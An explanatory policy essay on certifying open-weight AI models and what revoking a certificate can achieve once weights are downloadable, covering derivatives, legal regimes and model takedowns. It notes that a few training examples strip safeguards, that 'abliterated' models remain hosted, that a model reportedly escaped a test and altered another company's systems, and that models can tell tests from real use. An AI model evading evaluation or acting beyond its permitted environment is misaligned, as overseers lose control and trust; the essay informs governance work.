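# What revoking certification can mean for AI models whose weights cannot be recalled

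## Certificates, recalls and downloadable model weights

Certification is an old way of controlling products that can hurt people. A body outside the manufacturer checks the product against a published standard and issues a certificate, which that body or a regulator can revoke if the product later turns out to fall short. Some researchers propose certifying AI models the same way, and this works well enough when a model runs only on its developer's computers. But many capable models are files that anyone can download, and revoking a certificate does not by itself change or remove the copies. The effect of revocation then depends on who holds the copies, what they have done to them, and who has any authority over them.

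### Weights and who has access to them

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and gradually adjusts these numbers to improve its outputs. Training is expensive, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

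With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a contracted partner controls. Users send requests over the internet, through a chat application or an API (a channel that lets other software send requests). Every request passes through those computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, filter answers, ban a customer, tighten the safeguards overnight or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, the developer makes the weights available for download.

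Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to download. GPT-5 falls between these extremes because OpenAI let customers adapt it without giving them its weights. For revocation, the boundary between using a model through its developer and downloading it matters far more than the others. Once the weights can be downloaded, publishing the training data as well greatly helps researchers but doesn't make the weights any harder to recall.

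Downloadable models are usually not open source, although people often call them that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### How people make derivatives

Anyone who has the weights can change them, and the result is a derivative. The most common method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on extra data, such as legal documents or text in a language the original handles badly. Developers can also merge models by combining the weights of two or more, or compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student may share none of the teacher's weights,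 and because distillation needs only outputs, it also works on hosted models.

The same methods remove safeguards. Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can reverse this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes were enough to defeat techniques meant to make such tampering difficult. Further training can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data had this effect. The framework adds that one person who removes the safeguards can share the result, so one modification may serve many users.

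### What revocation, withdrawal and recall change

The usual definition of certification, "third-party attestation", comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020. Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure association, gives this definition on the *Certification* page of its glossary. Its *Attestation* page defines attestation as issuing a statement that a thing has been shown to meet specified requirements. A note to that definition adds that the statement conveys assurance but does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. So a certificate is a statement about a product by someone who did not make it, and any legal force it has comes from other rules, such as a law that forbids selling the product without one.

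Revocation ends a certificate, while suspension interrupts it, typically during an investigation. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes machine-readable certificates for AI systems, lists grounds for either step: a material incident, evidence that proves inaccurate or incomplete, a change to the system beyond its approved scope, or a regulator's decision to change the thresholds. The scheme treats the certificate as a system's right to operate and would publish every revocation in a verifiable public log, so that insurers, regulators and operators all see the same status. This works for operators who check the log and obey it, but a change to the log does not stop a downloaded copy from running.

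Withdrawal and recall act on the products themselves. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, and recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from the deployers who already have it, to end its service or to disable it. Revoking a car model's approval, by contrast, does not by itself take the cars already sold off the road.

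| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension or revocation | The legal status changes; the model runs until its developer stops it | The legal status changes; every copy still runs |
| Withdrawal | The developer takes no new customers | The developer and the hosting platforms stop offering the download |
| Recall | The developer switches the model off on its own servers | Each holder has to delete or disable a copy |

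Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines both withdrawal and recall by what a measure aims to do, so a recall that reaches few copies is still a recall. Recall can mean disabling a system as well as returning it, which suits software, since someone who sends a file back usually still has it. But the definition covers systems "made available to deployers", and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Recall therefore doesn't seem to cover a hobbyist's copy on a home computer. Article 3 also distinguishes an AI system from a general-purpose AI model, and its definitions of withdrawal and recall mention only systems. Published weights on their own look more like a model, which becomes part of a system when someone builds it into a product. Other articles of the Act provide the power to order either measure.

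### Why publication runs one way

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, as xAI did with Grok-1 after widening access in stages, but cannot recall them once they are released. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional". Their framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes some of the most capable open-weight models in the world. Z.ai has no commercial interest in making these models sound dangerous, which gives the description some credibility.

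Published model weights cannot be recalled because each download creates a complete working copy, which the holder can copy again, and copies need not send any information back to the developer. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is no way to roll back all the existing copies of a published model. They consider removal from a platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. AISI similarly says that halting downloads can slow the spread and that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. How much the spread can be slowed depends on how fast the copies have already spread.

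Open-weight models are hard to repair for the same reason. When the developer of a hosted model installs a fix on its own servers, every user has it from the next request. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version. As Bengio and colleagues note, it cannot guarantee that users will adopt the update, and the people who want the dangerous ability have the best reason to keep the old file. Flaws also pass into whatever others have built on the model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) warns that developers who release their weights will in effect be unable to decommission the systems that others make with them. The warning also covers developers whose weights leak, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

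Many users want this permanence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists among the benefits of open weights that they give users a dependable base no provider can change or retire. A hospital that has spent months checking a model for one task does not want it suddenly replaced. Any measure that made open-weight models easy to recall would reduce this benefit.

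### Who holds the copies

The developer trains the model and publishes it by uploading the weights to a host, a platform from which others can download them. (The EU AI Act calls a developer that puts a model on the market a "provider".) The best-known host is Hugging Face, where *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) counted more than 200,000 text-generation models.

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, by paying an inference provider, a company that runs the models on its own machines and sells access. Some of these companies are very large. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's own API at the end of March. Fireworks could switch off an open-weight model for all its customers. So although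 it is impossible to recall every copy of a model, a good deal of its use may run through a few companies that a regulator can contact.

A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, whether on its own computers, on rented cloud machines or through an inference provider. A modifier makes derivatives and often uploads them to a host, where they start a new chain under a new name. A private user runs a copy at home. One company can be several of these at once. The developer mostly does not know who they are. Tse and colleagues write that after release the developer can no longer observe how people use the model or trace misuse back to its source.

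### How close open-weight models are to the frontier

All this matters more because the best downloadable models are only a few months behind hosted ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. By this measure, on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that the real gap may be larger, because the closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

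Measurements of cyberattack skills give somewhat longer gaps. In mid-2026 AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 narrow hacking tasks and in simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On the tasks, it did about as well as closed models from 4 months earlier. In the networks, it did about as well as closed models from nearly 7 months earlier, but AISI treats this as the weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives that estimate for the next version, GLM-5.3. These figures come from different tests, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is still shrinking.

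In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone could download, had strong abilities of the same kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells competing hosted models, but the US government's testing centre had also published an assessment ranking GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

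Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Mozilla found that eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, but a certifier in Brussels or Washington should expect to deal often with developers abroad.

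### A certified model with a missed ability

Suppose a developer submits an open-weight model to an authorised certification body before release. The body tests it for dangerous abilities, finds nothing above the limits in the standard and issues a certificate. The developer then publishes the weights. Six months later, outside researchers show that the model can carry out a serious kind of cyberattack with little human help, an ability the tests had missed.

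This could happen without anyone cheating. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities can go undetected before release, partly because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Testers of an open-weight model also have to guess how people will later modify it. A loosely similar case has already occurred. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and on October 30 *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that the model could attack Firefox users through flaws whose fixes were public but not yet installed, using about $1,000 worth of computing. The case differs from the example because testers had already reported in September that the model was strong at cyberattacks in general. The October finding was a specific attack that worked against a product with 200 million users.

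The six months in the example is about how far open models lag behind closed ones. If models gain the dangerous ability as they become more capable in general, some hosted models will have had it for nine months to a year by the time anyone finds it in this one, and other open-weight models may be about to acquire it. Revoking this model's certificate does not affect these other models.

On the day of the discovery, the host still offers the file for download. Several inference providers run the model for paying customers, and companies have built it into their products. Other people have uploaded fine-tuned and compressed versions under different names, and an unknown number have copies on their own computers. The certification body can revoke the certificate the same day, but it doesn't control any of these copies.

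## What a certificate does and what revoking it takes away

The certification body in the example does control the certificate, and others may base their own decisions on it. A law may forbid selling the model without one, or an insurer may ask for one before it covers a hospital. Revocation works through arrangements like these, so its effects depend on what the certificate was used for.

### Five functions of a certificate

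A certificate's most familiar function is to permit sales. In the United States, nobody may sell a new engine of a regulated kind without a valid emissions certificate for its model year, according to a rule in eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations. According to *§ 1068.30 What definitions apply to this part?* (2011), a list of definitions from the US Environmental Protection Agency, a manufacturer whose certificate the agency revokes needs a new one before it sells any more of those engines. This requirement "does not apply to engines/equipment you no longer possess", so revocation does not affect the engines that customers already have.

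A ban on sales works well for engines because few people can build them. Anyone with a model's weights can supply more copies, so a ban that bound only the developer would not stop others from uploading the weights again. To stop new copies, a law would have to forbid anyone from distributing them.

A certificate can also be a condition of lawful use, like an airworthiness certificate for an aircraft. Only this function lets revocation make an existing copy illegal to run, even if the copy itself has not changed. For revocation to work in practice, a company using the model would have to learn of it, and somebody would have to be able to check whether the company had stopped.

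A certificate helps protect its holder from liability in court when the product injures someone. The effect of revocation depends on which date the court considers. If the model must have been certified on the day of the injury, revocation ends the protection for old copies as well as new ones. If it only had to be certified on the day of release, copies released before the revocation stay protected.

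Eligibility for procurement or insurance depends more on contracts than on statutes. A government department might buy only certified products, and an insurer might refuse to cover a company that runs uncertified ones. Revocation can then be expensive for a large organisation, but it has no such effect on someone who doesn't sell to governments and has no insurance.

The last function of a certificate is to inform people. Buyers who cannot test a model themselves learn from the certificate that someone else has tested it, and from a revocation that the result no longer stands. This requires no legislation, and the information can reach anyone in any country who looks for it. But if a certifier announces that it revoked a certificate because the model can break into computer networks, criminals also learn which model to download.

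| Function | Future copies | Existing copies | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | Everyone the law covers must stop supplying the file | No change | No change, unless the law treats them as the same product |
| Condition of lawful use | Nobody the law covers may start using one | Holders the law covers must stop | Must stop only if they relied on the original's certificate |
| Protection from liability | The developer supplies them without protection | Protection ends for later injuries, if the date of injury counts | Modifiers lose protection only if the certificate extended to them |
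| Procurement or insurance | Buyers and insurers turn the model down | Contracts may require a replacement | Buyers have to know which model the product came from |
| Information | People can see the warning before downloading | Holders learn of it if they check | Users learn of it only if someone has recorded the origin |

### What the certificate covers

The entries in the derivatives column depend on what the certificate covers. The narrowest choice is a single file, identified by its hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the file gives a different string, so anyone can check whether their copy matches the one the certifier tested.

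Fine-tuning or compressing the weights produces a model with a new hash and no certificate, even when a compressed copy behaves almost exactly like the original. Hashes therefore work better for granting assurance than for withdrawing it. A derivative that never had a certificate loses nothing when the original's certificate ends, and anyone can get past a list of revoked hashes by changing one number in the weights.

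Engine regulators have a similar problem with people who convert car engines for industrial use or land engines for boats. The EPA calls a company that does this a "secondary engine manufacturer" and treats it as a manufacturer. Changes that leave the engine in its certified configuration don't count as modifying it. A similar rule for models would require a fine-tuner to get a new certificate unless the change stayed within the original certificate's limits.

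Those limits are hard to set for models. A regulator can measure a modified engine's emissions and see whether they meet the standard. With a model, a few dozen training examples can remove the safeguards, so a small change can have a large effect. Requiring a certificate for every derivative would avoid that problem, but it would also cover a very large number of harmless hobby projects.

A certifier can instead certify a whole system, including the weights, the filters that check requests and answers, the monitoring, and the rules about who gets access. This is closer to what users of a hosted model interact with. But someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get most of the safeguards. If that person fine-tunes the weights and builds a new product around them, the old certificate no longer describes the model or the system.

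The broadest thing to certify is the developer's process, meaning how the company tests its models, keeps records and handles incidents. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an example from Illinois, where the legislature passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits of large AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The auditors check whether the company has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own published safety framework. A stranger's fine-tuning doesn't affect a certificate for a process, because it doesn't change what the developer does.

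So the discovery in the example would affect certificates differently. A certificate stating that this file lacks dangerous abilities would be wrong, and certificates for systems built on the file would need to be reviewed. A process certificate might remain valid, since even careful testers miss things. To revoke it, the certifier would need evidence that the developer had tested badly, and revocation would cast doubt on all the developer's other models.

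### Can anyone certify a model that others can change?

Some critics think that certifying an open-weight model makes no sense. Howard (2024), in *Politicians can't change math*, made this case against SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed later that year. As Howard described it, the bill would have made developers vouch, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability even after someone had changed up to 25% of its weights. Howard argued that changing less than 0.1% of the weights can completely change how a model behaves, and that no open developer could honestly give this assurance because developers cannot stop others from changing the weights. He compared the requirement to making a microwave manufacturer promise that its ovens would be harmless after customers had rebuilt them.

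Howard is right that nobody can guarantee what a published model will become. In the extreme case, someone could overwrite every number with the weights of a different, dangerous model, and the original would have contributed nothing. The important question for safety is how much easier the published weights make it to get a dangerous ability, and testers can investigate that. A certificate might state that a skilled team with a given budget tried to train the ability into the model and failed. This claim would be limited and could be false, but it would be coherent. The bill's 25% limit was poorly drawn, because fine-tuning can slightly change every number in a file at very little cost.

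The philosopher and technology-policy scholar Mark MacCarthy rejects a broader version of the objection, that requiring safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he criticised the Trump administration for apparently leaving open-weight models out of its voluntary safety reviews. He argued that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out.

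The comparison with closed models is the weaker part of this argument. Distilling a closed model requires sending its developer a great many requests, which the developer may notice and block, whereas someone who has the weights can work in private and finish in minutes.

MacCarthy does better with accidents. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1, one of its closed models, had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a contractor's mistake and had altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy saw no sense in testing that version less thoroughly just because people could download it. An accident of this sort doesn't require a user who wants to do harm, and companies that run a model as published would benefit from its safeguards whether or not a criminal elsewhere had removed them. (MacCarthy also wants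 bans on models that fail their reviews, enforced through platforms and cloud companies.)

The two positions overlap on unmodified models. Howard suggested as one alternative that developers could be responsible for how others use a model as long as nobody has changed it, and a certificate for an exact file fits that suggestion well. MacCarthy's case for safeguards is also strongest for unmodified models. They still disagree about how much a developer should have to show about modified ones.

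In the running example, the missed ability was in the file as published, so the certificate was mistaken and Howard's objection doesn't arise. Suppose instead that the researchers had found the ability only after fine-tuning the model on hacking exercises. If the certificate covered only the unmodified file, its claim would still be true and the certifier might have no grounds to revoke it.

### Revoking from now on and voiding from the start

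Ordinary revocation applies only going forward. For engines, the EPA can take the harsher step of voiding a certificate, which invalidates it *ab initio*, from the beginning. All the engines the manufacturer sold under it for that model year then count as noncompliant, including those sold before the agency acted. The manufacturer is liable for all of them and may face civil or criminal penalties.

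Under the rules for marine engines, as reproduced by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, the agency can void a certificate if, for instance, the manufacturer intentionally submitted false or incomplete information or failed to keep the required records. It cannot void a certificate merely because an engine performs poorly. The manufacturer can ask for a hearing.

Applied to open weights, this would distinguish a developer that disclosed everything from one that hid test results. If the developer gave the certifier everything it had and the tests still missed the ability, the certifier would revoke the certificate, and downloads from the six months before that would remain lawful. If the developer had seen the ability in its own tests and hidden the results, the certifier would void the certificate, and the developer would also be responsible for the downloads during those six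 months.

Voiding a certificate, like revoking it, does not recall any copies. It is useful because it gives developers a reason, before release, not to hide bad results. A developer who hides one risks more with every download and cannot reduce that risk later by recalling the copies. This matters more for weights than for engines, because an engine maker can repair at least some of the engines it has sold.

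A good reason not to use voiding more widely is that it would make certificates worth little to developers. If certifiers could void a certificate whenever later research found something new, developers would carry the risk of everything current tests cannot detect. Lawmakers would also have to protect deployers who had relied on the certificate in good faith. The EPA's definition makes the manufacturer liable, which would be a sensible rule for models too.

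### California's SB 813

California has considered using certificates mainly as protection from liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed the March 2025 version of the bill, under which the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. These bodies would have had to decertify products that stopped meeting their requirements. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage would have had a defence if the model was certified when the harm happened, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

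The bill tied the defence to the date of the injury, so decertification affected even old copies. In the running example, a person whom the model harmed in its fifth month would have faced the defence in court, but a person harmed the day after decertification would not, even if the copy involved was months old. Every company still using the model would therefore have had a reason to stop, wherever it had got the file.

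But the defence had serious drawbacks while it lasted. The committee read it as covering deployers and end users as well as developers, even when they were negligent. It gave the example of a company that notices safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but sends them out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also argued that deployers would be better off not looking for problems, because what they found might show that they had caused harm intentionally.

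The bill also gave certifiers mixed incentives. They would compete for developers' business, which the committee thought would encourage them to lower their standards. The attorney general could also end a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm, so a certifier that decertified a dangerous model might draw attention to its own mistake. In the example, this could delay revocation when speed matters most.

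The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer had taken due care. A court would start from that assumption, and the injured person could overturn it with evidence. The presumption covered only developers. The amendments also made clear that the private bodies would certify particular models and applications, not companies. The certifiers' plans still had to state which updates would require a new certificate, but it is unclear how that requirement would have applied to changes made by people other than the developer.

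Little of this is in the law. The bill stalled in May 2025, and legislators rewrote it several times in 2026. One version the Assembly committee analysed in July would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the final version passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0 on August 30, and that Newsom approved it on September 9.

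The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not create a certificate for models. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, taking account of misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, but those that do can pay market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

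If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit done to one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The provision covers harm from modifying or using a model as well as from developing it, so a fine-tuner could also cite an audit. This protection is far weaker than the 2025 defence, and the state has nothing to revoke when a model proves dangerous. The developer in the example could still cite its audit in court, where the injured person could point out what it had missed.

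California's power of revocation applies to the status of auditors. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that unregistered auditors may not carry out audits covered by the law from then on. These audits examine a company's internal controls, processes or systems, so they are closer to certifying a process than a model file. A draft federal bill described by the Assembly committee takes a similar approach, in which licensed verifiers would audit large developers twice a year and a federal centre could revoke their licences. Revoking a careless auditor's licence may improve the next audit, but it does nothing about a model that the auditor has already passed.

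### Certificates under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, private organisations called notified bodies can issue and revoke certificates, but only for certain "high-risk" AI systems. *Article 44* of the Act limits a certificate to five years for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws and four years for AI in listed sensitive uses. The notified body can extend it after a reassessment.

If the notified body finds that a system "no longer meets" the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or revoke the certificate, in proportion to the problem. The Act calls revoking a certificate "withdrawing" it, which is different from withdrawing a product. The provider can keep the certificate by correcting the fault before a deadline, and it can appeal. The phrase "no longer meets" suggests a system that has changed, but a notified body would probably also apply it to one that was always dangerous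 without anyone knowing.

A provider that has published its system for download might satisfy the notified body with a corrected version while copies of the faulty one stay on other people's computers. The provider would then keep its certificate even though much of the danger remained.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, these certificates cover the provider's quality management system, which is a process, and each AI system, whose technical documentation the notified body assesses separately. The notified body may examine the weights only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. The provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantial modification always needs one, even if the modified system stays with the same deployer.

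An amendment that took effect in July 2026 clarifies that when someone else becomes the provider by changing a system in this way, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new provider needs its own assessment, so revoking the original certificate doesn't automatically end the derivative's certificate.

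The original provider must help the new one, including by telling it about known limitations and failures. In principle, makers of derivatives could learn of a missed ability this way. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a developer who publishes a system for anyone to download has good reason to specify this.

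Few AI systems will have one of these certificates. The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, says that among the eight listed groups of sensitive uses, only biometric systems may need a notified body. Providers in the other seven, which include hiring and education, assess themselves, so they have no certificate for an outside body to revoke. The rules for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives a start date of December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

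Where certificates exist, revocation provides some useful information. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies* reproduces the rule that notified bodies must report every suspended or revoked certificate to the national authority that supervises them. That authority can also suspend or end a notified body's own designation, under a provision published by the Future of Life Institute. California will have a similar power over its verifiers.

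The Act has no certificate for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes the large language models behind most chatbots. The European Commission has not asked the standards bodies to write standards for these models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would. The open-weight model in the example therefore could not have got its certificate under the Act, although a face-recognition product built on it might have one. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but that power is separate from certification.

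### Authorising each deployment

*AI Deployment Authorisation*, a January 2026 proposal by the engineer Daniel Djan Saparning, would make certificates a condition of lawful use. Each certificate would cover a particular use of a model, not the model itself. For example, it might cover one hospital using the model for one clinical task, together with the data, the human oversight and the means of shutting the model down. The same weights could therefore have a certificate in one hospital and fail to get one in another.

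An assessor would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on five scales: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, control and auditability. In safety-critical fields, every score must reach a threshold set by the regulator, so a good score for auditability cannot make up for a poor one for control. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet a deployment needs a high score to pass. High numbers must therefore mean low risk, but the paper doesn't explain this. It also doesn't report a trial of the scheme.

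Each certificate would have an expiry date, a digital signature and a hash of the documents behind the decision. The hash shows whether anyone has altered the documents since the assessment, but not whether the model now running is the one the assessor tested, because the paper's list of contents doesn't require a hash of the weights. A hospital could fine-tune its model without telling anyone, and its certificate would still look valid in the public log. Adding a hash of the weights would help inspectors check whether a model had changed, and help regulators find every certified deployment of a model that turned out to be dangerous.

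Saparning expects insurers to do most of the enforcing by refusing to cover uncertified systems, starting in places such as hospitals, ports and power grids. Legislators would write the scheme into law later. This could plausibly reach copies that already exist. An insurer doesn't need to find the file on a hospital's computers if the hospital has to declare what it runs and knows it could lose its cover for a false declaration.

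In the example, regulators could revoke the authorisation of every deployment that used the model, and hospitals and banks would probably replace it quickly. That would reduce the risk of the model misbehaving in their systems, but the main danger is that criminals could use it for serious cyberattacks, which the researchers found it could carry out. Revocation would not stop those criminals, because they have no certificate or insurance to lose.

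## What happens to copies after a model is taken down

A criminal can use a model that isn't certified, but still has to get a copy of it. Suppose the developer in the running example deletes the model's official page on the day of the discovery, and the host agrees to keep it down. Anyone who looks for the model under its own name will find nothing. But by then, people have been downloading, compressing and fine-tuning it for six months.

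### The missing page

Many programs download a model from its host by name during installation, so removing the model makes those downloads fail immediately. Removal can also create a security risk, because an attacker who takes over the abandoned name can supply a different file and run code on the victim's machine. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Microsoft's and Google's AI platforms and thousands of open-source projects were exposed to it because they retrieved deleted models by name. A host can prevent the attack by reserving the name and replacing the files with a notice about the removal.

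Taking a model down does not delete the copies people have already stored. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of Hugging Face's download records, covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, or about 2,600 per model on average. The number of people who hold a copy of a typical model will be lower, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly.

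Usually nobody has a list of who has copies. But Hugging Face lets developers ask for contact details before a download, as Gorwa and Veale (2024) explain in *Moderating model marketplaces*. A developer who had used this option could at least write to everyone on the resulting list. The site did not verify the addresses, so some would be false.

### People who save models in advance

Some people collect models because they expect hosts to remove them. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models imitating real people. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the models, and users organised an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Giving notice may have been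 fair to uploaders, but it also meant that everyone knew which models to copy and how soon.

Gorwa and Veale describe the same reaction to stricter Civitai rules in 2023. One user spent an hour saving models of celebrities and complained that it "would take me days to download everything". This suggests archivists have to choose what to save, and that obscure models are more likely to disappear than famous ones. A public announcement that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks would make it famous, and so probably less likely to disappear.

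Newer projects copy models before anyone has asked for their removal. Pirate Face mirrors models from Hugging Face using BitTorrent, in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it, so there is no central server to shut down. Its home page, *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, advertises more than 669,000 eligible models. It also gives each file's hash so that downloaders can confirm they have the real weights.

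Copies shared over BitTorrent may not be permanent, even when they are promised to be. One page of BitTorrent copies listed only one computer sharing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765-gigabyte model, and seven sharing a popular model from Alibaba's Qwen family. People have little reason to give up disk space for a file that Hugging Face still offers. If Hugging Face removed the DeepSeek model, the BitTorrent copy would depend on that one computer until others joined it.

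*LibreAGI* (2026), an article on a Korean forum for AI programmers, describes a members-only archive that tries to keep models from being lost. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that only one person holds. The archive had 33 entries at the end of November 2026, and in 23 of them someone had removed the model's trained refusals. All the originals were still on Hugging Face, so the members were saving models they thought might disappear later.

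Copies can also stay on the same host under a different account. For example, a user-run Hugging Face account called Hugging Face's *backups* holds 15 models, including a copy of DeepSeek-R1-0528. Its user asks the company in the description not to delete it. A host that removes only the developer's page would miss copies like these, but it could easily find exact copies by their hashes.

### Takedowns since 2019

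In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it after a public outcry. Other people made copycat versions and posted a reverse-engineered model on GitHub, though it lacked the original's easy-to-use interface. GitHub quickly removed these models, but Gorwa and Veale found that several copycat projects still seemed to be available on the site in autumn 2023.

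Developers of language models have had similar trouble. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, saying it had missed a toxicity test required before release. Users who had already downloaded the weights uploaded them again. The running example is similar, except that the developer acted after six months instead of a day. In August 2024 Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, but the model remained available from other accounts.

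Withdrawn datasets can stay in use for years, even among people who aren't trying to evade anyone. In 2021, Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined research papers that cited datasets of images of people. They found that researchers kept using two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, after their creators withdrew them in 2019. Some used surviving copies, and others used new datasets derived from them. Some of these researchers probably didn't know about the withdrawals, and a clear notice might have stopped them.

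Hosts can act against derivatives when they know what the derivatives were built from. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users make recordings of Xi Jinping singing. It said this was because the licence of one of the model's components prohibited political activities. Gorwa and Veale were troubled by the removal because the model could also produce legitimate satire. But the case shows that a host can enforce a condition set by someone further up the chain. A revocation would need the same kind of enforcement to affect derivatives.

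Enforcement is often patchy. In July 2025, journalists at Transformer, a publication about AI, sent Hugging Face a list of models for making sexual images of real people. The company removed only some of them and did not ban the prolific uploaders the journalists had named, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

The same happened with models for hacking. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". An abliterated model's weights have been altered so that it no longer refuses requests. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. In July, the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with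 labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", and many were still there in November.

That figure counts uploads, and removing safeguards doesn't make a weak model more capable. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to break into computers, but removing a model's refusals doesn't prove it was designed for that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply an "answering machine". Hugging Face didn't explain why it removed one model and left others. If the title was the reason, the uploader could avoid removal by choosing a more neutral one.

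The policy might not even cover the model in the running example, a general-purpose model that nobody designed for cyberattacks but that turned out to be good at them. The host would need a rule about what a model can do, or a legal duty to act on revocations.

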